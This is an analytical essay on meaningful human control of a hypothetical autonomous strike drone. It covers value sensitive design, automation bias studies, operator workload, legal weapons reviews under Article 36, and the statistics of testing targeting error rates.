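The army proposes that the drone and the officer exchange short signals every thirty seconds instead of staying in constant contact, which would make the officer harder for the enemy to locate. But the officer might notice an approaching tractor thirty seconds late, and at 30 km/h a tractor covers 250 metres in that time. To treat this as a trade-off, the ministry would have to decide how much extra danger to people in the fields it would accept to make the officer safer. Any such figure would be hard to defend to those people, who gain nothing in return.

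The staff instead set a minimum requirement that the officer have a live picture from the start of the search until the last strike is over. Beyond that, the engineers may protect the officer in any way they like, so the drone sends nothing on the flight out, when it cannot attack. If the flight takes 25 minutes and the search 10, the drone transmits for 10 minutes out of 35.

This solution required new wording because an earlier draft had demanded "permanent radio contact". The staff changed this to contact whenever the drone can attack, which protects civilians equally well. The army had suggested a more drastic change, which was to define control as the officer's approval of the limits before launch. That would have removed the conflict over the link from the file without making the families on the road any safer. It helps to ask whether the people a value is meant to protect would accept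 the new wording.

Keeping records can conflict with secrecy, because a full recording lets an investigator see what the officer saw, but an enemy who obtained it could learn what the camera fails to recognise. Sometimes a new technical option is better than any compromise between existing ones. The Amsterdam Economic Board's *Value hierarchy* retells an example from a lecture by van de Poel. The Dutch had planned to dam the Oosterschelde, a tidal inlet, to protect the land from floods. Fishermen, water sports enthusiasts and environmental organisations objected because the saltwater ecosystem would disappear. Engineers then designed a barrier that closes only in severe weather, which protected the land and kept the water salty.

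In the ministry's own, more modest design, the outside office stores each recording in encrypted form, and only a prosecutor investigating a strike receives the key. This prevents the brigade from deleting the evidence and the office from reading it. The design eases the conflict but does not end it, because the relatives of a dead bus passenger would still have to rely on the prosecutor's account of what the recording shows.

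The staff also decide that if jamming ends more than half of the searches in realistic trials, the ministry will cancel the drone instead of relaxing the rule about the link. They set this limit now because officials who have already paid for a prototype will find reasons to change the rule.

### Attempts to apply the method to weapons

The ministry's engineers have little earlier work to copy, because most writing on value sensitive design for weapons stops before the technical investigation.

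Cummings came closest to building something. In 2006 she used the control interface of the US Navy's Tactical Tomahawk cruise missile as a case study to teach engineers all three investigations of value sensitive design. An operator can redirect this missile in flight, and may have only minutes to choose a new target. Cummings considered human welfare the most important value, and linked it to distinction and proportionality. She also tested such an interface with operators, in the experiment that Sharkey cites as evidence against approval buttons. Her work concerned the screen and the software behind it, and did not involve a weapon that selects its own targets.

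Her paper on accountability shows how much a single missing requirement can matter. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing everyone on board. The crew believed the aircraft was descending towards them, but it was climbing. Their display did not show how fast its altitude was changing, so they had to compare readings and calculate this in their heads or on paper during combat. Investigators found no fault in the hardware or software. The system met its specification, which did not require it to display the rate of altitude change.

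Cummings also warns that an interface can act as a "moral buffer" by letting people distance themselves from their actions. She supports this with Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which participants believed they were giving electric shocks to another person. By her account, 70% refused when they could see the person, but only 35% refused when they could not. The experiments involved neither weapons nor automated advice, so they make a moral buffer plausible but do not measure it. They give the ministry another reason to show the officer a target's surroundings rather than only a symbol on a map.

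*Meaningful Human Control of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Riebe, Schmid and Reuter, 2020) used the method to identify 23 values in 43 documents, mostly from the 2018 UN talks but also including interviews and company press releases. Time came up most often, in 77 passages, followed by predictability in 74 and reliability in 70. The possibility of human intervention came up in only 21.

These counts show what people talked about, not necessarily what matters most, and the count for time includes some remarks about the procedure of the talks. The analysis also found a tension between efficiency and control, which is more useful to a designer. Passages about efficiency tended to mention cost and speed, and seldom ethics or control, although precision and efficiency sound like qualities of a well-controlled weapon. A faster weapon leaves less time to intervene, so developers have to weigh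 speed against the time needed for intervention.

Riebe and colleagues derive several proposals for interfaces and software:

- The weapon should not fire automatically once it has identified a target.
- The operator should have to answer yes or no to each attack.
- The interface should list the steps by which the software detected the target.
- Developers should record and evaluate the individual steps when they train recognition software, and document the design process.

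The researchers carried out only the conceptual investigation and built nothing. An officer who must answer yes or no may also approve out of habit, as people often do with approval buttons. The ministry's staff still borrow two of the ideas, explainability and traceability. Explainability means the officer can see which features of an image led to the label "armoured". Traceability requires that an investigator can also identify the people who chose the settings during development.

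In 2019, Umbrello proposed basing design requirements on the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and starting mainly from the values of military stakeholders. He leaves open how to translate a value such as proportionality into a technical requirement, which is the hardest step. Boshuijzen-van Burken adds that a weapon embodies value choices, for instance in its sensors, before anyone programs a legal rule into it.

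Two years later, *Towards a Value Sensitive Design Framework for Attaining Meaningful Human Control* (Umbrello, 2021) adapted the method to machine learning. Software that learns can be opaque even to its makers, and it can change until it no longer embodies the values they built in. The dissertation therefore makes three changes to the method. Designers start from an existing set of principles for socially beneficial AI, distinguish values a system should promote from those it must merely respect, and keep monitoring and redesigning the system throughout its life. The framework extends to requirements and prototyping, but Umbrello presents it as a proposal. He and van de Poel set out the same changes in an article, using a Covid-19 contact-tracing app as the example.

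Boshuijzen-van Burken calls her article a primer because it prepares for a design process without carrying one out. When she reviewed the literature in 2023, she found few reports of a complete process (all three investigations and a resulting design) for any technology, and none for autonomous systems. Engineers may have used the method without publishing, especially on secret projects, in which case people outside those projects cannot learn from their mistakes.

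### Whether the method can rank values

Critics object that value sensitive design helps people identify values but not decide which should take priority. Manders-Huits (2010), in *What Values in Design?*, argues that it lacks an ethical theory for dealing with trade-offs. The ministry's hierarchy has the same gap, because it makes the minister's choice of *k* visible but provides no basis for judging whether 99 is better than 999.

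Some defenders reply that the method is not morally empty, since Friedman and a co-writer, according to Boshuijzen-van Burken, treat justice as one of three objective values that belong in every project. *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* (2022) reports an empirical study in which different ethical theories led people to see different things in the same technology, and argues for using several theories together. Someone considering the consequences of the ministry's drone might start by counting deaths, while someone considering duties might ask what the officer owes to each driver. Other defenders answer that people with different theories can still agree on a practical decision.

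Using several theories makes designers less likely to overlook a value, but it does not help them rank the values they find. This problem is somewhat less serious for weapons than for most products, because the law already settles some rankings. The law requires feasible precautions, but it does not specify how much extra danger an officer must accept to protect people in the fields. The ministry has to supply its own moral argument on that question, which the method only helps it record.

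### Users who override the design

Designers also cannot determine how people will use what they build. Armies developed drones that civilians now fly to film events. People under pressure may want to change any setting that protects civilians. A brigade could mark a larger area than the staff intended, or order an engineer to switch off the limit on how old pictures can be.

The usual answer is that design can make misuse slower, harder and easier to notice, even if it cannot prevent it. In the ministry's software, the brigade can shorten a search but cannot lengthen it without the outside office, and the record shows every change. The engineers also leave out any function that would let the drone attack without an order. Umbrello's idea of monitoring a system throughout its life would also help, because designers who learn how soldiers use a weapon can correct it.

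These measures work against a hurried captain but not against the ministry, which owns the software and can have it rewritten. The minister's regulation, which he cannot change without informing parliament, is a better safeguard against such a rewrite. The objection is therefore right about design on its own, but it is much weaker where laws and institutions support the design.

### Making a bad weapon look acceptable

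A careful design process may also win support for a weapon that should not exist. This worry is reasonable because some advocates openly recommend value sensitive design as a way to win support. Umbrello's 2019 paper aims to promote social acceptance of autonomous weapons, and Boshuijzen-van Burken concludes that the method can help to gain public support for developing them, provided that designers choose stakeholders carefully and inclusively. *Shaping technology around the human experience*, in which a team at the University of New South Wales advertises its services, lists "limiting negative PR" among the benefits.

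Defenders can point out that armies will develop these weapons anyway, and that a weapon designed without regard for civilians would be worse. Public support is also not suspect if people give it for good reasons. Boshuijzen-van Burken wants ethicists and designers to begin by asking why anyone would want an autonomous weapon, so they need not assume that one should be built.

This reply is convincing only if a process can end in refusal. An outsider can look for signs of that, such as a useful feature the designers gave up or a condition under which they promised to stop. The ministry can show both, because it accepted that jamming would disable the drone and set a limit beyond which it would cancel the project. It has no answer for the adviser who thinks a human being must consider each crew before an attack and doubts that a glance at a screen is enough. The staff attach her dissent to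 the specification so that nobody can present the document as unanimous.

### The missing evidence

The UNSW team also describes its method as "proven to yield better design outcomes than non-value sensitive processes". To prove this for weapons, researchers would have to give two teams the same task and budget, with only one team using the method. Officers would then try both systems without knowing which team had built which. The researchers could count how often an officer stopped an attack in time, how often a civilian vehicle came close to being hit, and whether an outsider could reconstruct each decision afterwards. They would also have to report the extra cost and delay.

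None of the work on weapons described here compares a value-sensitive design process with an ordinary one. Cummings tested operators at different levels of automation. The Australian survey measured which features people preferred, but didn't check whether those features made anyone safer. Boshuijzen-van Burken, who also works at UNSW, wrote in 2023 that there was no account of how useful or feasible the method is for designing autonomous systems. The case for the method therefore rests on the plausible idea that people make fewer moral mistakes when they have to write down their reasons.

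The ministry's experience so far fits that idea, since the staff thought of limiting the age of the picture only when they had to justify the ten-minute search. But their specification still lacks the minimum time an officer must have to study a target's surroundings and decide. The staff can't derive that number from the value of protecting civilians, so they will have to measure how long officers need at a screen.

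## Dividing the work between operator and machine

The ministry's specification lets an officer refuse any attack, but the staff do not yet know how long an officer needs to study a vehicle and its surroundings. Extra time will not help an officer who accepts the label "armoured" without question. To make a real decision, an operator needs time, some information from outside the machine, an understanding of how the machine fails, and the authority to refuse. Speed, workload and automation bias can each take these away, even when a person formally approves every strike.

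### How operators lose the ability to decide

Armed forces buy targeting software largely to save time. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) describes American units that use the Maven Smart System, which helps identify targets in images and other data. Twenty people achieved results comparable to those of an Iraq War targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 support staff. A commander could use the time saved to think longer about each target or to attack more targets.

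A person can also get control too late to use it. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an automated car that suddenly hands control to its driver in difficult traffic. The driver is holding the wheel but has not been following the traffic. An officer who watches an empty plain for fifteen minutes and then has eight seconds to judge a vehicle is in much the same position.

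Independent information lets an operator catch the machine's mistakes. If soldiers at an observation post report a tractor by radio, an officer has reason to doubt the software's label "armoured". An officer who sees only the drone's picture may make the same mistake as the software, especially at dusk. Workload also matters, because an officer can call the observation post about one vehicle but not about ten at once.

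Operators usually learn a machine's weaknesses through experience. In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, the political theorist Elke Schwarz points out that frequent software updates make this harder. An operator may learn that a drone confuses one kind of trailer with an armoured car, then receive a version that makes different mistakes.

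An officer may have the authority to refuse on paper but not in practice. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) discusses "double binds", in which an organisation gives people a duty without the power to carry it out. An officer with a formal right to refuse is still in a double bind if the commander treats every refusal as a missed target. Automation bias has a similar effect even without pressure from the commander, because the officer is free to refuse but rarely does.

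### Experiments on following a machine's advice

Automation bias leads to errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss something because the machine did not flag it. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it is reliable. An officer with this tendency might ignore a correct warning that a vehicle is an ambulance.

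Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had 7 or 10 seconds to judge each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random, and the researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing.

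People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had an estimated 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25% for people with somewhat more and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this. Skill at the task also mattered. People who got every practice round right changed their answer after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right.

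The estimate for the most knowledgeable people is the least certain, because there were few of them. Three quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 25 correctly answered both questions in a short AI quiz. The advice was often right, so changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake.

Kahn and colleagues therefore looked separately at wrong advice. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The analysis covered the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against a guide to the aircraft. When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer in an estimated 8% of cases and the comparison group in 18%. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested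 adviser as for one still in testing, while the comparison group hardly distinguished between the two.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the difference, but they cannot prove it. The cadets were better at the task from the start, with 77% of practice answers correct against 52%, although the difference remained after the researchers allowed for this. The earlier survey also dates from 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

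Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of the rounds analysed. This figure is probably misleading as evidence that excessive distrust was much more common than excessive trust, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a correct first answer and there was nothing to change. The cadets received AI advice in about 44% of their 1,180 easier rounds, or roughly 519, which is close to the 516 rounds analysed.

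Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found that people deferred to a machine far more often. In their first experiment, 135 participants saw eight images of places for 0.65 seconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had carried. A humanlike robot agreed or disagreed at random. Participants, who had been reminded that mistakes could kill children, then answered again and chose whether to fire a missile.

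When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58% of cases and their decision about whether to kill in 62%. Their accuracy fell from 72% to 54%, so they would have done better to ignore the robot. Whether the robot stood in the room or appeared on a screen made no difference, but people who considered it more intelligent changed their answers more often. Those who changed their answers were still about as unsure as before. Some therefore fired because the robot disagreed, without being convinced that it was right.

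The rates in the two experiments are not directly comparable. Holbrook and colleagues counted only disagreements, whereas the West Point study's rounds with wrong advice include some in which the participant had already made the same mistake as the AI. The participants and tasks also differed. Still, one likely reason for the gap is that people could check the aircraft against a guide but could not look at the vanished symbol again. In both experiments they gave their own answer before hearing the advice, so committing to a judgement first is not enough to guard against wrong advice if people cannot verify that judgement afterwards.

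*Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a field study of advice on ethical military decisions, is more reassuring. Participants with a robot adviser often doubted its moral authority. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer", and nobody mentioned following the robot blindly. However, few people would describe themselves as following a robot blindly. Someone can also distrust a machine's morals and still believe its report about a vehicle.

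### Whether explanations help

Software that explains its advice might make operators less likely to follow it blindly. In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021) studied explanations in a simulated pandemic. Experienced ambulance nurses played a doctor who worked with a software partner to send patients to intensive care, an ordinary ward or home, with too few places for everyone. The researchers designed three forms of teamwork that gave the software different degrees of autonomy. Different types of explanation covered how confident the software was, which facts had influenced it, and why it ranked one option above another.

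The nurses hardly used the explanations during the task, although they called them useful afterwards. Van der Waa and colleagues think time pressure or too much trust in the software may explain this. The ministry had planned to show officers which features of an image led to the label "armoured". Such explanations may help an investigator more than an officer with seconds to decide.

The nurses felt in control when they saw the consequences of a decision soon after making it, but felt less control and less responsibility when the consequences came much later. If officers react the same way, those who only set a drone's limits before launch may feel less responsible for its strikes than those who watch the strikes happen.

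The study relied on interviews and on what nurses said while working, but people can feel in control without having control. An officer, for example, could feel fully in control of a drone that has just destroyed an ambulance. Van der Waa and colleagues therefore propose also measuring whether the team's behaviour follows the official ethical guidelines and whether it matches the moral values of the people in the team.

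### What laboratory tasks leave out about combat

Participants in these studies knew that nobody would die. Holbrook and colleagues say they wanted to convey the gravity of the decision, not to model how armed forces identify targets. Hepworth and colleagues describe pressures that research on civilian robots does not capture, such as injury, impaired senses, mental exhaustion and the death of a team's leader. These pressures could make soldiers more dependent on a machine, but soldiers might also stop listening to a machine that has failed them once.

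The advice in the experiments was also wrong about half the time, far more often than a fielded system's would be. An officer might see a hundred correct labels before a wrong one. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. In this respect, the laboratory results may understate the danger.

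Errors of omission matter most to the ministry, and the aircraft experiments could not measure them. For example, an officer may correctly accept the label "armoured" but miss a family behind the vehicle.

### Schwarz's argument about moral agency

The experiments measured how people behave during a short task, whereas Schwarz is concerned with how working inside such systems changes people. She describes the operator as one part of a network of sensors, software and screens that influences what the operator notices and which actions seem possible. She rejects the common view that a weapon is a neutral tool which its user directs.

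Schwarz uses the theory of responsibility on which the tracking and tracing conditions are based, but reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. She argues that AI-supported weapons make it harder for operators to see themselves as moral agents, know enough about what they are doing and make their own decisions. The software reduces a situation to the data it can process, which may leave out friendship, fear or a change of loyalty. A list of targets then prompts the operator to act rather than to ask whether there should be an attack.

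An operator may know a human commander well enough to recognise prejudice in an order, but would find the same prejudice much harder to recognise in software trained on unfamiliar data. People also tend to treat an opaque machine as the expert and themselves as novices.

Schwarz expects people who rarely exercise moral judgement to lose the ability over time. Her concern therefore goes beyond operators' mistakes. She holds that killing should remain "troubling and morally challenging", and fears that it will become a choice between recommendations. She doubts that people can keep morally meaningful control over such weapons, although she values the concept in law for guaranteeing at least some human involvement. If she is right, adding an officer to the ministry's drone does not solve the problem and may weaken that officer's conscience.

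Schwarz supports the argument with philosophy and psychology, but does not follow operators over several years. The closest experimental evidence comes from civilian life. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after losing access to it, and even extended the bias to ambiguous cases. This supports the claim that a machine can change how people judge, but the task was classification, so the results do not show that soldiers lose their sense of right and wrong.

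The West Point results suggest that training may give people some protection. Schwarz accepts that training and long experience could help, but she thinks constant software updates undermine them. Her argument is most persuasive for opaque systems that propose many targets quickly. It still applies, but less strongly, to a drone that shows an officer a few vehicles an hour. In response, the staff have officers regularly judge scenes without labels, and they forbid software updates during a deployment.

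### Measuring the operator's share

Douer and Meyer propose a number for how much a person contributes to what a system does. They use entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. If *Y* is the machine's output and *Z* is the action that follows, the human share is

*H*(*Z* | *Y*) / *H*(*Z*).

The denominator is the uncertainty about the action, and the numerator is the uncertainty that remains once the machine's output is known. The measure is therefore the fraction of the uncertainty that comes from the person.

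Suppose a machine recommends attack half the time, and an operator departs from its recommendation at random in 5% of cases. Attacks still happen half the time, so *H*(*Z*) is 1 bit. Someone who knows the recommendation can predict the action correctly 95% of the time, and the remaining uncertainty is

−0.05 log<sub>2</sub> 0.05 − 0.95 log<sub>2</sub> 0.95 ≈ 0.29 bits.

| How the operator behaves | Human share |
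|---|---|
| Never departs from the recommendation | 0 |
| Departs at random in 1% of cases | about 0.08 |
| Departs at random in 5% of cases | about 0.29 |
| Tosses a coin and ignores the machine | 1 |
| Always does the opposite | 0 |

The operator who tosses a coin gets the highest possible score without thinking about any target. The measure therefore shows how much the operator influences the outcome but not how well they judge. An operator who refuses at random can score the same as one who refuses equally often but only when the machine is wrong. An operator who studies every case carefully but always agrees with the machine scores 0, the same as one who always agrees without looking.

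The score also depends on which cases are counted, so a supplier could choose whichever figure looked better. Suppose the ministry's drone presents the officer with half the vehicles it examines, and the officer refuses to attack 5% of those and cannot attack the others. The officer's share is about 0.14 over all the vehicles but 1 over the presented vehicles alone, because the machine always recommends attacking those and all the variation comes from the officer.

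The measure is more useful for showing how the human share changes as machines improve. Douer and Meyer model a perfectly rational operator who knows exactly how good the machine is and shares its designers' priorities. In their model, the human share falls below 20% once the machine is more than twice as good as the person at telling targets from other objects. With a share that low, keeping a person in the loop may change very little, though the operator need not be lazy or biased, since relying on a better machine is sensible. If the operator fears a wrongful attack far more than the designers did, the share rises, even with a better machine.

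Having a human in the loop or on the loop can produce the same share when time plays no role. The model leaves out time and assumes that the system and its surroundings stay much the same, so the staff cannot use it to determine how long an officer needs. They decide to use the measure only as a warning. If an officer's share is close to 0 over many cases that include known software errors, they will investigate, but no drone will pass a test because of a high score.

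### Approval, veto, limits and handover

van Diggelen and colleagues recommend making as many moral decisions as possible before a mission, when people have time to think, and using control in real time for late changes. In their view, a machine may carry out a moral decision that people have already made, but may not make one itself.

That boundary is not sharp. A guided torpedo carries out a decision to attack a particular ship, while a vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat leaves much more open to interpretation. The ministry's drone would fall between the two if its planners specified only "armoured vehicles".

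Researchers describe the possible arrangements as team design patterns, which are reusable plans for who does what, when tasks change hands, and how people and machines share information. These patterns can include approval or limits set in advance, and can also let a machine do routine work and hand over decisions it identifies as morally difficult.

| Arrangement | Main advantage | Main weakness |
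|---|---|---|
| A person approves each attack | Nothing happens if the person does not act | Approval can become a habit |
| A person can veto each attack | It works when there is no time for approval | Distraction or delay lets the attack go ahead |
| People set limits in advance | They have time to consult others and think | The limits may no longer suit the situation |
| The machine hands over difficult decisions | The person can concentrate on fewer cases | The machine may not recognise a difficult case, or may hand it over too late |

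The staff combine limits with approval. They have already rejected the veto, and they do not trust the drone to decide which cases are difficult, because it could miss people under trees. They let the drone withdraw a target if it detects someone nearby, but an officer must still examine every remaining vehicle.

### A screen that leaves room for judgement

The experiments lead the staff to change the order of work. Hiding the label would have achieved little while the drone showed officers only vehicles above the 99% threshold, because they would have known how the machine had classified each vehicle from being shown it.

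Beside the road, officers now mark targets on the live picture before they see any labels. On the closed plain, the software still selects vehicles, but it mixes in some that it has rated as civilian. In both places, an attack requires both the officer's order and the software's 99% rating. An officer who decides against an attack cannot reverse that decision after seeing the label "armoured". The army will miss some tanks this way, but officers will not fire because a machine disagreed with them, which is what the participants in the robot experiment did.

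This arrangement protects civilians only if officers and software do not make the same mistakes. Both rely on the drone's camera, so the staff also give officers the radio reports from observation posts, which the software does not use.

In this invented exercise, the staff find the minimum viewing time by showing thirty officers recorded scenes, some with a wrong label, a protected ambulance or people beside a tank. Officers notice the reason to refuse in 61% of such scenes after 10 seconds, 82% after 20, 93% after 40 and 94% after 60. The staff choose 40 seconds, and the software accepts no attack order before then. The picture stays live throughout. Officers notice fewer reasons to refuse when other vehicles are waiting on the screen, so the staff show one vehicle at a time and allow no more than six in a ten-minute search.

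### Blame without control

Even at 40 seconds, the officers missed 7% of the reasons to refuse. If a family is killed in wartime because of one of these misses, the record will show the name of the officer who ordered the attack. That officer will be easy to blame, which will be convenient for everyone who designed the screen, set the time limit or demanded more strikes.

Researchers call a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the passengers, and an operator can similarly absorb the blame to protect the rest of the system. Van Diggelen and colleagues apply the idea to people who become scapegoats for a design that never gave them enough time or awareness. A moral crumple zone differs from a responsibility gap because there is someone to blame, but that person lacked the control that would make the blame fair.

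Officers should still answer for carelessness, such as giving an order without looking at the picture. To distinguish carelessness from an impossible task, the staff record how long each officer had to decide, how many vehicles they had already judged, and which reports had reached them. An officer does not have to justify a refusal, and a commander may not use refusals in a performance review.

The results of the exercise, including the 7%, become part of the specification. The minister personally signs for that figure, so that nobody can claim after a strike that the ministry expected its officers to notice everything.

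## Testing the weapon and reviewing its legality

The minister has accepted responsibility in writing for the mistakes officers make at a screen, but nobody has measured how often an officer and the drone together would attack the wrong vehicle. The ministry needs this figure partly for its weapons review. It must complete this review before its army uses a new weapon, to check whether using the weapon would break international law. When software helps pick the targets, reviewers can hardly judge this without test results.

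### What reviewers decide

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges a state to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon "in some or all circumstances". Buchan (2026) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that reviewers look for a specific rule about that kind of weapon. If they find none, they turn to general rules, such as those against unnecessary suffering and indiscriminate attacks. They judge the weapon's normal or expected use, not every possible misuse.

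Reviewers do not have to consider ethics. Some lawyers think they should apply the Martens clause as a separate standard, but Buchan finds that state practice does not support this. The drone could therefore pass its review even if the adviser who wants a human being to consider each crew still thinks using it is wrong. The organisation Article 36 argued for similar reasons that national reviews may be too narrow for autonomous weapons, because these raise ethical and political questions that states should discuss together.

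The word "some" lets reviewers approve a weapon with conditions. Buchan imagines an unmanned vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes soldiers from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but far less accurately at high speed, on unstable ground and in bad weather. Reviewers could give commanders a checklist so that they use the vehicle only in conditions where it is accurate.

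A single legal review may not be enough for an autonomous weapon. A rifle works much the same in a village as in a desert, and reviewers can leave it to the soldier to distinguish combatants from civilians. When software does part of the soldier's job, its behaviour depends on the light, the traffic and any changes the enemy has made to its own vehicles. Reviewers must either foresee all these conditions or approve the weapon only for those in which it has been tested.

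If the ministry removed the drone's ability to attack, it would still have to review the drone. Buchan argues that Article 36 also covers decision-support systems that help people find targets, such as Israel's Lavender.

### Who must review weapons and who does

More than 170 states have joined the protocol, which requires them to review their weapons. The United States and Israel have not joined but review theirs anyway. Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm research institute SIPRI says that fewer than 20 states are known to have a formal review procedure. The ICRC knows of 15 to 20 that conduct their own reviews, and says that many others rely on manufacturers or on other states' reviews. The true number may be higher, because states often keep reviews secret and the available counts are old. Buchan, writing in 2026, still had to cite one from 2019.

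Part of the reason may be that Article 36 gives states no concrete guidance on how to organise a review, as SIPRI (2017) notes. A state can assign the task to a committee, an official or even a commander. Cost is also a factor because weapons with autonomous features require complex performance tests, so SIPRI (2015) sees a strong incentive for states to share information. But a buyer cannot simply adopt the seller's conclusion. The allied government that asked about the ministry's drone would have to review it again for its own roads and legal duties.

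Some governments want faster reviews. In September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to finish legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Under a corrected memo from November, officials must record any delay or refusal of a request to use such weapons as a "risk of inaction", reports Vincent (2026) in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. A fast review is easier to defend for these weapons than for the ministry's, because the drones they shoot down usually carry no people. The deadline need not shorten the tests, since the ten days start only once the reviewers have the information they need.

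### Software that changes after the review

The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, by two American officers, describes a scenario in which an enemy puts tyres on its tanks and targeting software no longer recognises them. Engineers might need to retrain the software within hours. It is unclear whether lawyers would then have to review the weapon again.

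Article 36 applies to "new" weapons, and Buchan counts an old weapon as new after a material change. Making a drone lighter to save fuel is not a material change, but modifying defensive software so that it pursues an enemy into the enemy's own networks is. Under US Army rules, a legal opinion is no longer valid if soldiers substantially change a weapon's intended use or expected effects. Retraining a weapon's software falls somewhere in between. The software would still be used to find tanks, but it might now mistake a farm trailer loaded with tyres for one.

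The two officers suggest letting lawyers in the field conduct preliminary reviews, or letting regional headquarters review changes to a system that has already passed review. Either would save time. But a lawyer near the front has no test range, and Buchan doubts that commanders and their legal advisers can always judge complex AI without technical experts.

The ministry already forbids updates during a deployment. Between deployments, it now requires testers to run each new version on scenes that the supplier has never seen. If the new version does worse than the old one in any condition, or its target profile has changed, the reviewers start the review again. The ministry also copies a rule from the Pentagon's new software guidance, described in MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Developers who use AI to write or test software must record the models,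 versions and significant datasets, which makes it easier to see what has changed.

A weapon that learns in use could change without an update. *Legal reviews of in situ learning in autonomous weapons* (2023) examines a popular proposal to review such weapons periodically in the field. A weapon could learn to act unlawfully and do so before the next review. Each review must therefore cover what the weapon does now and everything it might reasonably learn before the next one. This is practical only if engineers tightly restrict what it can learn. For example, a weapon might be free to learn to aim ahead of a moving target, but not to fire closer to civilians. Even then, each copy could learn something different, so reviewers would have to reach all of them during a war. The ministry avoids the problem because its drone is not allowed to learn during a mission.

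### What a clean series of trials proves

Suppose officers and the drone complete 300 trials without a wrongful attack. Their true error rate could still be above zero. If it were 1%, the chance of a clean series would be 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%. Testers who want 95% confidence can therefore rule out error rates above about 1%, but not lower ones. In general, after *n* independent trials without an error, the upper bound *p* satisfies

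(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The ministry would need about 3,000 trials without a wrongful attack to lower the bound to 0.1%. One wrongful attack in 300 trials would raise the bound from 1% to about 1.6%. The true rate may be much lower than these upper limits, but an army that knows only that the rate is below 1% has to allow for up to ten wrongful attacks in a thousand.

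The formula assumes independent trials, which are hard to arrange. If the staff fly 30 missions and count ten trials on each, with the same vehicles in the same light, the ten trials may tend to succeed or fail together. The staff then learn little more than they would from 30 trials, and the bound is about 10%. The overall bound may also not hold for particular conditions. If only 30 of the 300 trials take place at dusk, the bound for dusk is again about 10%. And if engineers correct the software after each failure and repeat the same scenes, a final series without failures mainly shows that they have corrected those failures.

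Testing the software and the officers separately and multiplying their error rates can understate how often both fail together, because dusk makes both less reliable at once. If the software wrongly accepts 1% of civilian vehicles as targets and officers miss 7% of the reasons to refuse, multiplying gives a combined failure rate of 0.07%, but the real rate could be much higher.

Even independent trials may not resemble war. Testers cannot stage the panic of families under fire, and the enemy will look for disguises that nobody has tested. Buchan mentions that someone could alter a school bus so that software mistakes it for a military transport. UNIDIR's *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis* (2026) catalogues realistic situations in which armed forces could use autonomous weapons. Testers could draw on these to avoid choosing only easy scenes, although no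 catalogue can include tricks that the enemy has not yet invented.

The current US directive on autonomous weapons requires realistic tests, but President Trump ordered an update in June, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports that the Pentagon will use competitions, exercises and performance in combat to decide which autonomous systems to expand. Combat is the most realistic test, but testing a weapon there puts people near the targets at risk.

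### Why half of the flagged vehicles can be the wrong ones

Software that recognises vehicles equally well in two places can be far more dangerous in the one where a smaller share of vehicles are lawful targets. Suppose 1,000 vehicles pass through the area beside the road, 50 of them lawful targets, and the software is right 95% of the time on both kinds. It flags about 48 of the 50 targets, but it also flags 5% of the other 950 vehicles, or about 48 more. About half the vehicles it flags are therefore not lawful targets. The supplier can still truthfully advertise 95% accuracy, but software that never flagged anything would be equally accurate, because it would be right about the 950 vehicles that are not targets.

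When this software flags a vehicle, the odds that the vehicle is a target are multiplied by 95/5, or 19. Beside the road, those odds are 1 to 19 before the flag, so they are 1 to 1 after it. Elsewhere, the odds before the flag are different, which changes the odds after it.

| Place | Lawful targets | Other vehicles | Targets flagged | Others flagged | Wrong share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
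| Beside the road | 50 | 950 | about 48 | about 48 | 50% |
| Beside the road, with ten times the civilian traffic | 50 | 9,500 | about 48 | 475 | 91% |
| A few fields where a patrol has just seen armour | 40 | 60 | 38 | 3 | 7% |
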